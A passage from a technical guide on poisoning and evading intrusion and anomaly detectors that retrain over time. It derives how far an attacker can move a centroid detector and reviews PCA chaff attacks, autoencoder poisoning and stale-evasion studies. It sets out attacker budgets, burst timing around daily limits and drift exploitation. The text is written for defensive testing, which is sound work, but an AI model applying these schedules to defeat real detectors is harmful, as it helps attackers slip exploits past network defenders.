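| What to state | Two-phase version | Version over time |
|---|---|---|
| State of the detector | One average, fixed after training | The 10,000 stored requests, which change with every acceptance |
| Benign traffic | Same distribution in training and use | Varies over the day and changes when the site does |
| Budget | 500 of the 10,000 training requests | Up to 500 accepted requests a day, 30,000 in all |
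| Poisoned requests that enter training | Any that the attacker supplies | Only those within the radius of the current average |
| Feedback | None while poisoning; full view of the finished detector | Acceptance or refusal of each request, at once |
| Update schedule | One training run | After every accepted request, and the attacker knows this |
| Poisoning and evasion | Separate analyses | The attacker moves the average and pads the exploit |
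| Harm | Share of exploits missed in one test | One accepted exploit on any of the 60 days |
| Defender's response | None | Stops updates and restores an older copy above 1% refusals |

The budget and the 1% rule are assumptions that an operator should replace with figures from the real site. In both versions, the attacker knows the features, the radius and the stored requests, a cautious assumption taken from Kloft and Laskov. It is less cautious to treat the attack as over once the operator steps in, because the copy the operator restores may already contain poisoned requests.

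The operator's rule limits the attacker in a way that the two-phase version cannot represent. It allows refusals of up to 1% of the 10,000 daily requests, or 100 a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, ordinary visitors account for about 10 of these, which leaves the attacker about 90 refused probes a day to find the boundary. As the average moves towards the exploit, the detector may refuse more ordinary visitors, and each additional refusal leaves the attacker one fewer refused probe.

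## Calculating how far an attacker can move an updated detector

In the web server's threat model, the attacker can get up to 500 requests accepted each day. Whether that is enough depends on how far each request moves the average. For most learned detectors, nobody has a formula for that distance, but the server's detector is simple enough that we can derive one with a few lines of algebra.

The first such calculations are in Nelson's 2005 master's thesis and in *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model* by Nelson and Joseph (2006). Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, write that the problem arose in the design of virus and intrusion detectors, which an attacker might systematically mislead. Nelson and Joseph's detector kept every request it had accepted. Kloft and Laskov extended the analysis to sliding windows in 2010 and published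 the full version in 2012.

### The best poisoned request

Let c_0 be the centre of the ball before the attack, c_i the centre after i updates, and r the fixed radius. Let a be an arrow of length one that points from c_0 towards the exploit. The displacement is

D_i = (c_i − c_0) · a / r,

which counts only movement towards the exploit, measured in radii. An exploit that lies d radii from the original centre starts d − 1 radii outside the ball, so the detector accepts it once the displacement reaches d − 1. An exploit three radii from the centre needs a displacement of two.

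If the detector starts with n requests and keeps everything, accepting a new request x_i moves the centre to

c_i = c_{i−1} + (x_i − c_{i−1})/(n + i).

If it has a window of n requests and drops x_old to make room, the new centre is

c_i = c_{i−1} + (x_i − x_old)/n.

The attacker wants x_i to lie as far towards the exploit as possible, but the detector discards anything outside the ball. The attacker therefore does best by placing x_i on the boundary, one radius from the current centre in the direction of the exploit: x_i = c_{i−1} + r·a. Each accepted request moves the boundary, so the next one can lie slightly farther out. This calculation assumes that the attacker knows the centre exactly, that the detector's data were clean when the attack began, and that the radius never changes. Kloft and Laskov remark that if the detector also learned its radius, attackers could poison that too.

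### When the attacker supplies all the data

Suppose first that no ordinary traffic arrives. In a detector that keeps everything, the i-th poisoned request moves the centre by 1/(n + i) radii. Adding up the steps gives

D_i = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Solving for i gives a minimum of n(e^D − 1) requests to reach a displacement of D. With n = 10,000, a displacement of two takes at least 63,891 requests, and a displacement of four takes at least 535,982. The number grows exponentially with D because every poisoned request enlarges the training set, which reduces the effect of the next one.

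A window removes this protection. The calculation is easiest for a detector that subtracts the current average each time instead of a particular stored request. Setting x_old = c_{i−1} makes every step exactly 1/n, so D_i = i/n. A displacement of two now takes 20,000 requests, and four takes 40,000. Kloft and Laskov conclude that such a detector "cannot be considered secure" if the attacker controls all the data.

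Real windows drop a particular request, and the choice makes a difference:

| What the detector drops | Displacement after i poisoned requests | Requests needed for two radii, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At most ln(1 + i/n) | At least 63,891 |
| The current average | i/n | 20,000 |
| A random request | i/n on average | About 20,000 |
| The oldest request | (1 + 1/n)^i − 1, for the first n requests | About 11,600 |
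| The request most similar to the new one | Roughly linear, with a speed that depends on the data | No formula |

The web server drops its oldest request. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as essentially the same as dropping the average, since under both rules the attacker's moves do not affect what leaves next. The growth is linear in the long run, as they say, but the same update formula gives a faster attack. During the first 10,000 poisoned requests, the requests that leave are ordinary ones scattered around the original centre. Each new request lies D + 1 radii ahead of them on average, so it moves the centre by (D + 1)/n radii instead of 1/n. The centre has moved 1.72 radii after those 10,000 requests and reaches two radii after about 11,600. The figure of 20,000 is therefore too high for the server.

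Kloft and Laskov simulated a detector that drops the stored request most similar to each new one, using 100 stored points and 500 poisoned ones in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. The displacement still grew linearly, although this rule looks safer because it preserves variety in the window. In low-dimensional spaces, the centre moved about as far as that of a detector that keeps everything, but in high-dimensional spaces it moved even faster than i/n.

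They explain this with a rough geometric argument. A new point advances the window by about its distance from the point it replaces. If n points fill a d-dimensional ball evenly, that distance is about n^(−1/d) radii. For 1,000 points, it is 0.03 radii in two dimensions and 0.97 in 250. Preserving 99% of the variance in the web requests they recorded took about 250 dimensions, so this rule would give a web server little protection.

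#### Updating in rounds

These formulas are for a detector that is updated after every request. Barreno and colleagues also considered an attacker who has a fixed number of retraining rounds. The detector checks every request in a round against the same boundary, so if it keeps some of its old data, its centre moves by less than one radius per round, however many requests the attacker sends.

If a detector keeps all its training data, the attack that needs the fewest requests makes the training set grow by the same factor in each round. The original calculation assumes no ordinary data at the start. If the detector instead starts with n ordinary requests, the attacker needs at least n[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1] requests over T rounds. With n = 10,000 and D = 2, the attack is impossible in one or two rounds. It takes 260,000 requests in three rounds, about 83,000 in ten and about 66,500 in sixty.

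A window that keeps no data from one round to the next gives much weaker protection. If the server retrained once a day on only that day's 10,000 requests, an attacker who supplied all of them could move the centre exactly one radius a day and would finish in two days, using 20,000 requests.

### When ordinary traffic pulls back

An attacker rarely supplies everything. Let ν be the probability that the next request comes from the attacker, and suppose for now that the detector accepts all ordinary requests and that their average stays at the original centre. Under the rule that drops the average, a poisoned request moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. An ordinary request moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change is

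[ν − (1 − ν)D]/n.

The forward and backward movements balance at D = ν/(1 − ν). Starting from zero, the expected displacement after i requests of both kinds is

E(D_i) = [1 − (1 − (1−ν)/n)^i] · ν/(1 − ν),

which never exceeds ν/(1 − ν). With a share of 5%, the limit is about 0.053 radii. It is 0.25 radii at 20% and one radius at 50%. To reach two radii under these assumptions, the attacker needs a share of at least two thirds. At exactly two thirds the centre approaches the goal without quite arriving, so in practice the share has to be a little higher.

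An exploit d radii from the original centre is therefore out of reach, on average, if d − 1 is greater than ν/(1 − ν). The 2012 paper misstates this condition in the sentence after the formula, where it reverses the inequality and uses the exploit's distance from the centre instead of its distance from the boundary.

Kloft and Laskov call this limit a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for a detector that keeps all its data. But the exponential bound applies to an attacker who supplies all the data, and the limit applies to one who supplies only a fraction. If an attacker supplies the same fraction to a detector that keeps everything, the centre approaches the same limit more slowly, so the detector's memory affects only how quickly the centre moves. With a share of 5% and n = 10,000, the windowed detector's centre has covered practically the whole distance after 100,000 requests,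 and the other detector's centre has covered about 90%.

A recursion in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* leads to a similar conclusion. After each task, the model keeps a fraction c of its old value and takes the rest from the new data. If an attacker shifts the data of every task by the same amount Δ, the average error follows

m_t = c·m_{t−1} + (1 − c)Δ.

For any fixed c below 1, the error approaches Δ, and a larger c only slows the approach. The error stays limited even though the attacker poisons every task, because the shift is fixed relative to the truth. On the web server, the boundary moves with the centre, so an attacker who supplies all the traffic can move both without limit.

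#### Luck and timing

The limit applies to the average displacement, and the actual centre fluctuates around that average. For a share of 5% and a window of 10,000 requests, Kloft and Laskov's formula gives a long-run standard deviation of at most about 0.0075 radii, which hardly matters. For a window of 100 requests, it could be as high as 0.075 radii, which is more than the limit itself. An attacker who can follow the centre could then wait until chance moves it far enough for the attack to work.

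Timing is a bigger problem because the derivation treats each arrival as an independent draw, which makes the attacker's share the same at every moment. The web server's threat model allows the attacker 500 accepted requests per calendar day, so the attacker can send 500 just before midnight and 500 just after. If hardly any ordinary requests arrive in between, those 1,000 requests move the server's centre by about 0.105 radii, twice the limit for a 5% share, and the attacker can send the exploit a minute later. A threat model that relies on the limit therefore has to restrict the attacker's share of every window rather than of every day.

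Allowing for the worst possible timing can make a guarantee very loose. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that recalibrate themselves on recent data without labels. With a window of 4,000 and blocks of 100, the paper's correction for data that arrive in dependent blocks raises the allowance for error to about 0.4, far more than the margin in its experiments. The uncorrected method passed all 840 tests on bursty data, but those tests did not include bursts arranged by an attacker.

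### When the detector starts refusing ordinary requests

The limit also depends on the detector accepting every ordinary request, an assumption that Kloft and Laskov drop next. As the ball moves, some ordinary requests fall outside it, so they no longer enter the window or pull the centre back.

This can make the two-thirds figure badly wrong. Suppose every ordinary request lies 0.9 radii from the original centre, at right angles to the direction of the exploit. Once the centre has moved D radii, its distance from those requests is √(0.81 + D²). When D passes 0.436, this distance exceeds one radius, so the detector rejects all ordinary traffic and learns only from the attacker. An attacker with a 31% share can move the centre up to 0.45 radii, which is enough to reach that point. The attacker can then move the centre to an exploit three or even thirty radii away.

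Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false alarm rate. If it exceeds a cap α, the detector returns to its original centre and the attack has failed. Below the cap, refusals help the attacker in two ways. At most a fraction α of the ordinary requests stops pulling the centre back. The refused requests also tend to lie on the side away from the exploit, so the average of the remaining ones can shift towards it by up to about α. Including both effects gives

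E(D) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

If the attacker's share is 5%, the bound is 0.054 radii for a cap of 0.1%, 0.058 for 0.5% and 0.063 for 1%. A small cap therefore has little downside and prevents the runaway. It would also stop the attack on an exploit three radii away, even if the attacker's share were well above two thirds. The proof assumes that ordinary requests lie within one radius of the original centre, so a ball centred two radii away contains practically none of them. The alarm would sound long before the centre moved that far, provided that some ordinary requests were still arriving.

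The proof requires ordinary traffic to be symmetric around the original centre along the line of the attack. It also assumes that the operator always knows the true false alarm rate and can return to a clean centre. The operator in the web server's threat model restores a copy from seven days earlier, which may already contain poisoned requests, so the bound would apply only to movement from that copy's centre. The formula that defines the reset also has its inequality reversed, but the paper's prose describes the rule correctly.

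### Real web requests and exploits

To test the formulas, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of traffic to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random and generated 69 attacks from 20 real exploits. They then adjusted the attacks to resemble the ordinary requests in everything except the malicious content.

The 20 exploits lay surprisingly close to the ordinary traffic. With the radius set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the nearest was 0.058 radii outside the ball and the farthest was 0.179. An exploit three radii from the centre helps show how the formulas differ, but all 20 were much closer than that.

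At such short distances, keeping all the data makes little difference at first. With n = 10,000 and no ordinary traffic, reaching the farthest exploit takes about 1,960 poisoned requests if the detector keeps everything, 1,790 if it drops the average, and 1,650 if it drops the oldest request. The detector that keeps everything becomes much harder to move only after it has collected far more data.

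In one experiment, the attacker supplied all the new data to a detector that stored 250 requests. Each time the detector added a new request, it dropped the stored request most similar to it. Building poisoned requests out of real bytes required several approximations, and the centre moved at about half the speed of i/n. The attack still succeeded for every exploit, after replacing 2% to 35% of the stored requests.

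Kloft and Laskov then calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need to control for each exploit when ordinary traffic continues. Solving the limit for this share gives ν = D/(1 + D). The required share ranged from 5.5% for an exploit against the administration tool ALT-N WebAdmin to 15.2% for one against WebDAV, a file-sharing feature of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server. The text of the 2012 paper gives the range as 5% to 20%, but its table supports the 5% to 15% they gave in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010).

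Simulated attacks agreed well with these numbers. Against the detector that drops the average, the WebDAV attack failed with a share of 14% and succeeded with 16%. The WebAdmin attack failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%. A separate test with the WebDAV exploit as the target measured false alarms during attacks with various shares. From this test, 0.5% was judged a reasonable cap, high enough not to disrupt normal operation.

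The shares in their table leave out the extra movement that such a cap permits. With a cap of 0.5%, the guarantee for the WebAdmin exploit holds only up to a share of about 5.0%, and with the web server's cap of 1%, it no longer holds at 5%. An operator could then no longer use the bound to rule the attack out, although the attack might still fail because the bound may overstate the displacement.

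The midnight burst would put more exploits within reach. A displacement of 0.105 radii covers four of the 20, and padding could add others.

### What happens when ordinary traffic moves

The limit ν/(1 − ν) assumes that the average of ordinary requests stays the same throughout the attack. But operators use a window because they expect that average to change. If it stayed the same, freezing the detector would work just as well.

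The experiments cannot show how much this matters, because Kloft and Laskov sampled their ordinary requests at random from the ten days, which removed any change over time. During the simulated attacks, they drew ordinary traffic repeatedly from the same 500 requests. The close agreement between theory and simulation is good evidence that the algebra is correct and that real byte strings can carry out the attack, but it is not evidence about traffic that drifts.

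They did not analyse drift, but adding it to their recursion is easy. Suppose the average of ordinary traffic settles μ radii from its original position, in the direction of the exploit, and the detector keeps accepting that traffic. Ordinary requests then pull the centre towards μ instead of 0, and the expected change per request becomes

[ν + (1 − ν)μ − (1 − ν)D]/n.

This is zero at

D = μ + ν/(1 − ν).

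The drift is simply added to what the attacker can achieve. The attacker now needs a share of (D − μ)/(1 + D − μ), and if μ is at least D, the detector will eventually accept the exploit without any poisoning. Even a small drift can make a large difference, because the exploits lie so close to the boundary:

| Exploit | Distance outside the ball, in radii | Share needed if ordinary traffic stays put | Share needed after a drift of 0.05 radii towards the exploit |
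|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Pajax Execute | 0.107 | 9.7% | 5.4% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 11.4% |

An attacker with a 5% share could reach none of these exploits before the drift and two of them afterwards. Drift in the opposite direction would make the attack harder by the same amount. But over a long period the attacker can choose when to attack, so the analyst should use the largest plausible drift towards the exploit.

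The length of the window affects the amount of drift. At 10,000 requests a day, the difference between night and noon largely averages out within the window. At a million a day, the window is so short that the centre moves with the time of day, and an attacker could wait for the hour when ordinary traffic most resembles the exploit.

#### Why more memory is no free solution

An operator could slow the attacker down by keeping more data, but the detector would also adapt more slowly to legitimate changes. Suppose the server discarded nothing and had collected a year of requests, 3.65 million in total, when the site's owners redesigned it. If the new requests still fell inside the ball, the centre would take another year to move halfway to the new average. With the server's one-day window, the centre would move the whole way in a day.

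The attacker faces the same delay. An attacker who supplies all the new data would need about 715,000 requests to get the WebDAV exploit accepted by the detector with a year's memory, and 1,650 with the one-day window. The update formula is the same for a redesign and an attack, so changing n speeds up or slows down both.

This conflict remains even with a cap on false alarms. A site redesign can push ordinary requests outside the ball and set off the alarm, and the detector then returns to an even more outdated centre. The operator has to work out whether requests were refused because visitors were using the new pages or because an attacker had moved the ball.

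The conflict remains in newer theory. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* bounds how much detection power a detector loses by allowing for anomalies in its recent data. When drift is negligible, the loss shrinks towards zero as the proportion of anomalies falls and the window of recent data grows. With drift, part of the loss remains even when there are no anomalies. The paper calls this remainder the price of drift-robustness.

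Guarantees for other kinds of learner can also depend on stable data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) gives approximate upper bounds on the damage an attacker can do to a classifier when the defender removes outliers and trains on the remaining data. The bounds assume that the training and test data have nearly the same distribution, and that removing outliers hardly changes the clean data. Kloft and Laskov's simpler limit makes a similar assumption, that the detector accepts every ordinary request.

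### Why the formulas do not apply to neural detectors

Kloft and Laskov show that these results still hold after a kernel, a fixed mathematical transformation, maps the data into another space, where a ball can correspond to a complicated region of the original space. Not every point in the new space corresponds to a real request, so the formulas may overestimate how far an attacker can move the detector, which is acceptable in a security analysis. The symmetry assumption behind the bound with a false alarm cap can fail for some kernels.

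However, the formulas apply only if the transformation stays fixed. A detector could use a frozen neural network to turn each request into a list of numbers and update only the average of those lists, and the formulas would apply to that average. If the operator also retrains the network, each update changes the space, so distances measured before an update cannot be compared with distances measured after it.

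The calculation is possible for the centroid detector because every stored request has a weight of exactly 1/n and its effect depends only on where it lies. When a network is retrained, the effect of a training example depends on the other examples, their order and the current parameters. The example can also change the score of inputs that look quite different from it. Because a network has no single centre to move in a straight line towards the exploit, an attacker has to search for effective poisoned data.

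Ordinary traffic may not pull a network back either. The limit ν/(1 − ν) exists because every ordinary request pulls the single centre away from the exploit. A network can learn to accept something new in one region while its behaviour elsewhere hardly changes. The timing-pattern attack by Ariffin and colleagues required write access to the stored data, but it hardly affected overall accuracy, which shows that a large amount of correctly classified traffic need not cancel a small amount of poison.

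A cap on false alarms may not reveal that an attacker is moving a neural network detector towards accepting an exploit. When a detector accepts only the requests inside a ball of fixed size, moving the ball towards the exploit leaves some of the old region outside it, and if ordinary requests lie there, the detector starts refusing them. A neural network can extend its accepted region towards the exploit without giving up any of the old one, so its false alarm rate could stay the same or even fall as the attack progresses. To find out how far an attacker could move such a detector, an operator has to run attacks against successive versions of it and measure the result.

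## Testing a detector across successive updates

To measure how far an attacker can move a detector, a tester replays recorded traffic in date order, runs the operator's real update procedure after each round, and lets a simulated attacker respond to every new version. The set-up strongly affects the result. In one published experiment, daily retraining undid most of an evasion attack, while in another, monthly retraining hardly weakened one. The experiments used different detectors, and one attacker worked from an old copy of the model while the other worked from the current one.

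### Four runs over the same traffic

A full test compares four runs. Each starts from the same trained detector and covers the same dates.

| Run | What the attacker does | What enters retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Drift only | Nothing | Recorded traffic |
| Evasion without feedback | Disguises attacks to get past the current version | Recorded traffic, without the disguised attacks |
| Evasion with feedback | Disguises attacks to get past the current version | Everything the update path would collect, including the disguised attacks |
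| Poisoning | Sends data meant to change later versions, then attacks | Everything the update path would collect, including the attacker's data |

In the drift-only run, the detector still receives the recorded attacks, but nobody adapts them to it. This run measures how much the detector would have declined without poisoning. Suppose a detector misses 4% of attacks in January and 12% in June while someone is poisoning it. If its miss rate rises from 4% to 10% in the drift-only run, poisoning accounts for only two percentage points of the eight-point increase.

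The two evasion runs differ only in whether the detector learns from the disguised attacks. If analysts label those attacks correctly, retraining may teach the detector to recognize them despite the disguise. If the detector trains on its own decisions, it may learn to classify them as benign. Poisoning needs a separate run because an attacker who only wants to get today's malware through has no reason to send data that won't help until three updates later.

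Each round follows the same order:

1. The attacker observes whatever the threat model allows and chooses the events to send.
2. The current version judges the recorded events and the attacker's events.
3. The update path selects and labels data, with realistic delays, and trains the next version.
4. The tester tries a fixed set of exploits on the new version and keeps them out of its training data.

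The tester has to compute the attacker's events again in every run. A poisoned detector soon differs from the one in the drift-only run, so events prepared against the clean versions would target models that the poisoned run never produces. The simulated operator should also behave like the real one. If the real operator would stop updating after an alarm, the simulated one should too.

Rounds within a run depend on one another, so thirty monthly results from one run are not thirty independent trials. The tester should repeat whole runs with different random seeds, starting dates and target exploits. Even if none of 20 independent runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

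### What to record

Let m_t be the share of attacks that the detector misses in round t, and b_t the share it misses in the same round of the drift-only run. The excess due to the attacker is

e_t = m_t − b_t.

The tester should record the miss rate, e_t, for every round t, along with false positives, because a detector can keep its misses low by blocking nearly everything. Time to failure is the number of rounds until e_t first exceeds a limit the operator set beforehand. Recovery time is the number of rounds from the attacker's last action until e_t falls below that limit and stays there.

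Here is an invented example in which the attacker poisons a weekly-retrained detector for five weeks and then stops:

| Week | Missed, drift only | Missed, poisoned | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 6% | 2 |
| 3 | 5% | 9% | 4 |
| 4 | 5% | 16% | 11 |
| 5 | 6% | 27% | 21 |
| 6 | 6% | 18% | 12 |
| 7 | 6% | 9% | 3 |
| 8 | 7% | 7% | 0 |

With a limit of 10 points, the detector fails in week 4 and recovers in week 7, two rounds after the attacker's last action. The average excess over the eight weeks is 6.6 points, so the detector would pass a test based only on the average. An operator who cares about total harm, whatever its cause, can also apply a limit to m_t.

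The report should also state what the attack required up to the point of failure, including the number of events sent, the attacker's largest share of any round, the number of probes, and what the attacker had to know about the detector. A year-long attack that needs few resources calls for a different response than a week-long attack that needs many.

### Poisoning a backbone detector week by week

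The best-known experiment on poisoning across updates dates from 2008 and 2009. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied the 54-link backbone detector, which looks for unusual surges of traffic, such as the floods sent to a victim in denial-of-service attacks. The data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 access points. Averaging over five-minute intervals gave 2,016 records a week.

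The detector relied on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions were enough to describe most of the normal variation. For each record x, the detector subtracted the average record c, removed the part that lay along those four directions, and measured what was left:

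score(x) = ‖(I − VVᵀ)(x − c)‖².

Here I is the identity matrix and the columns of V are the four directions. A high score means traffic has changed in a way that does not fit the normal pattern.

A flood along one route changes the traffic on every link of that route, moving x in a particular direction. If that direction makes an angle φ with the space of normal variation, a flood that moves x a distance δ adds roughly δ² sin²φ to the score. The attacker can reduce φ before the flood by sending extra traffic, which the researchers called chaff, along the route. If the chaff varies enough, PCA treats large changes on that route as normal and turns its directions towards them. Reducing φ from 60° to 20°, for example, would cut the flood's contribution to the score by 84%.

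The attacker controlled a single access point and could add traffic, called chaff, but could not delay other people's traffic or falsify the measurements. The researchers compared three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker added chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker watched one link and added more chaff when it was already busy, which increases the variance faster. A globally informed attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. Nobody could have that knowledge, but including this case helped the researchers find the limits of the attack.

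In the simplest version, the attacker added chaff for one week, the detector trained on that week's traffic, and the attacker launched the flood the following week. Huang and colleagues report that the locally informed attacker raised the share of missed floods from 3.67% to 28% by adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier summary, reported a rise from 4% to 24% for the same amount of chaff and found that 4% extra traffic was enough to double the baseline.

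#### Slower schedules

The researchers then ran the attack over many weekly updates. Each week they removed every record that the current detector flagged and trained the next detector on the rest. The attacker began with a little chaff and increased it by a constant factor each week, so that the detector would accept most of it. The researchers tried factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15, which double the amount of chaff in about 70, 35, 14 and 5 weeks respectively.

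The schedules with factors of 1.05 and 1.15 greatly increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. Removing flagged records did not prevent the increase. A one-week test could not have revealed this weakness, because the attacker cannot build on chaff that an earlier version of the detector accepted.

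The 2008 summary reports that an attacker could reach a 50% chance of evasion in three weeks with a 5% increase in volume from week to week. The size of this increase depends on what grows. If total traffic grows by 5% a week, it is about 16% above normal after three weeks. If only the chaff grows by 5% a week, the amount of chaff hardly changes in that time, and the result depends mainly on how much the attacker started with. The later account applies the growth factor to the chaff. A test report should therefore state the starting amount and what grows, as well as the rate.

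*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that gradual attacks needed much less chaff than faster ones and took only moderately longer. An operator who looks only for large weekly changes may miss gradual attacks.

#### What ANTIDOTE recovered

Using more than four directions did not protect the detector. The researchers instead built ANTIDOTE, a variant that looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation rather than a large variance. The median absolute deviation is the median of the values' distances from their median.

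A few extreme values can greatly change the variance without changing the median absolute deviation. For example, the nine measurements 96, 97, and so on up to 104 have a variance of about 6.7 and a median absolute deviation of 2. If an attacker raises the largest measurement to 200, the variance rises to about 1,000, but the median absolute deviation is still 2. ANTIDOTE also replaced the original threshold with one that extreme values affect less.

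Huang and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE substantially reduced the effect of outliers and could reject poisoned training data. Poisoning still degraded ANTIDOTE, but less than it did the original detector. This protection works only if most of the data is clean. An attacker who can alter more than half of the measurements on a link can move the median, and a long campaign gives the attacker time to alter that many.

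The experiment also shows why recovery should be measured separately. The detector trained only on the previous week's traffic, so one week without chaff would remove all the poisoned records from its training data. But the poisoned detector would still filter that week's records before its successor trained on them. If it discarded unusual but legitimate traffic, some of the damage could persist after the chaff stopped.

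These results are for a linear detector designed in 2004, with traffic from a research network of that period. The 28% figure is therefore weak evidence about current products, but an operator who removes flagged events and retrains on the rest is still using the procedure that this attack exploited.

### Poisoning autoencoders in industrial plants

Later work on industrial control systems at first suggested that neural detectors might resist gradual poisoning. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) attacked autoencoders that had learned a plant's normal sensor behaviour and were repeatedly retrained on new readings. They generated poisoned readings in two ways. One moved from normal signals towards those of the planned attack, in steps small enough for the current detector to accept. The other calculated how changes to the poisoned readings would alter the retrained model,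 and used this to improve the readings.

Both methods could hide only a few types and sizes of attack. On recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed in Singapore, the autoencoder still detected all ten attacks the methods were meant to hide, probably because sensors in a plant depend on one another. If the level in a tank rises, the flow into it should have been high, so one false reading may look wrong beside the true ones. An attacker who adds traffic to a backbone network is less constrained, because extra traffic on a route is plausible at almost any time.

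Kravchik and Shabtai then returned to the problem with Biggio in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021). They used the same two approaches and succeeded on real plant data as well as simulated signals. The earlier negative result is still evidence that these detectors are harder to poison than the backbone detector was, but it does not show that they are safe.

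A tester who fails to poison a detector should report how hard the simulated attacker tried, including the number of rounds and the methods used. It also helps to give the attacker more power until the attack succeeds. The operator learns much more about the margin of safety from finding that an attack succeeds only when the attacker controls half the sensors than from the failure of a single method.

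### When an evader's knowledge goes out of date

Retraining can also hinder an attacker. elShehaby and Matrawy tested what happens when an attacker needs a day or two to prepare, in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (March 2026). They trained three intrusion detectors on a public collection of network traffic from 2018 and retrained them daily on a random sample of all the data so far. The attacker had full access to each detector on day n and worked out which changes to the traffic's features would cause the most errors. The researchers then tested traffic with these changes against the detectors of days n, n+1 and n+2.

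The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed under projected gradient descent, which improves its changes over several steps. Before these changes, all three detectors caught nearly every attack.

| Detector | Day n | Day n+1 | Day n+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 0% |

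One update removed most of the attacker's advantage in each case, but not always all of it. The simple neural network still missed between a tenth and a seventh of the attacks. Its misses rose slightly on the second day, so an attacker's old knowledge does not necessarily become less useful with every update.

Missed attacks are a better measure of evasion than accuracy. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 58.4% on day n, but it missed only 8% of the attacks. Most of the errors were false alarms on about three quarters of the benign traffic, which the researchers had also altered. Someone who only wants to get an attack through has no reason to disguise other people's benign traffic, and usually has no way to do so, so false alarms should be reported separately.

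The result depends on the attacker not examining the model again. elShehaby and Matrawy did not let the attacker study the retrained detector, and none of the altered traffic entered retraining. Their test therefore covers evasion without feedback by an attacker with an outdated copy. If a detector retrains daily, an attacker who needs two days to prepare never has a current copy, while one who can repeat the analysis in an hour has a current copy for 23 hours a day.

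The amount of change between updates also matters. The dataset's creators staged different kinds of attack on different days, so one day's retraining may have changed these detectors more than it would on an ordinary network. The linear detector's complete recovery also suggests a large change, because if an update barely changes a linear boundary, a disguise that pushed traffic across the old boundary will usually push it across the new one.

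Updates can also help an evader by chance. As the two researchers point out, a disguise that failed against one version may work against the next. The tester should therefore try old disguises as well as newly computed ones on every new version. An attacker who saves failed attempts can retry them with almost no effort.

### Why the test should attack the current model

In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (May 2026), Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues studied a neural network that learns from each example once and then discards it. Their experiment shows how misleading a weaker test can be. They argue that a tester should attack the final model in use, because disguises made for an earlier version may no longer work against the boundary the network has since learned.

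The experiments covered several forms of adversarial training, in which a model trains on disguised examples with correct labels. Offline training used disguises that were all generated against a version of the model trained only on ordinary data. Online training generated each disguise against the current version. The finished models were then tested against two attackers. One had full access to the finished model, and the other prepared disguises on a separate neural network, hoping they would also fool the finished model.

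The table shows average accuracy over a range of attack strengths for images that the model classified correctly before the attack. USPS is a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing pictures.

| Training | USPS, full access | USPS, separate network | Fashion-MNIST, full access | Fashion-MNIST, separate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.7% | 48.4% | 24.4% | 79.8% |
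| Offline adversarial | 12.6% | 63.8% | 14.9% | 82.1% |
| Online adversarial | 25.9% | 57.3% | 34.0% | 79.9% |

Offline training did best of the three methods on both datasets in the easier test, which used the separate network. Against an attacker who knew the finished model, it did worst, and worse than no adversarial training, so a defender who ran only the easier test would have chosen the wrong method.

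Cairns and colleagues attribute the failure of offline training to outdated disguises in the training data. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison of the two tests does not isolate it, because the easier test used a different network rather than an old copy of the same one. Online generation was also not enough by itself, since on two other image datasets it left the model less robust than ordinary training did. Their most successful method also chose which disguises to learn from and introduced weak ones before strong ones.

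They also found that adversarial training can reverse how disguised and ordinary digits rank on the network's match score, which measures how well an input fits what the network has learned. Before adversarial training, disguised digits had lower scores than ordinary ones, so a threshold on the score could help reject them. After one kind of adversarial training, disguised digits had the higher scores. A standard measure of how well the score separates the two groups, for which 0.5 is no better than chance, fell from 0.72 to 0.38. An operator who kept the old threshold would have been more likely to reject ordinary digits than disguised ones. Step 4 of each round should therefore test any thresholds and alarms that depend on the model's scores, as well as the model's decisions.

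These experiments used images, and every attack altered pixels directly. They are good evidence that testing against the wrong model can reverse a ranking, but they do not show how often that happens with network traffic or malware.

### Android malware under three conditions

In November 2026, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro ran three of the four comparisons on real Android apps in *More Is Never Less*. They used 224,965 Google Play apps, trained each detector on those from 2021, and updated it every month until December 2024. Each month, active learning gave the detector correct labels for the 400 apps it classified with the least confidence. They reported results for the last 30 months.

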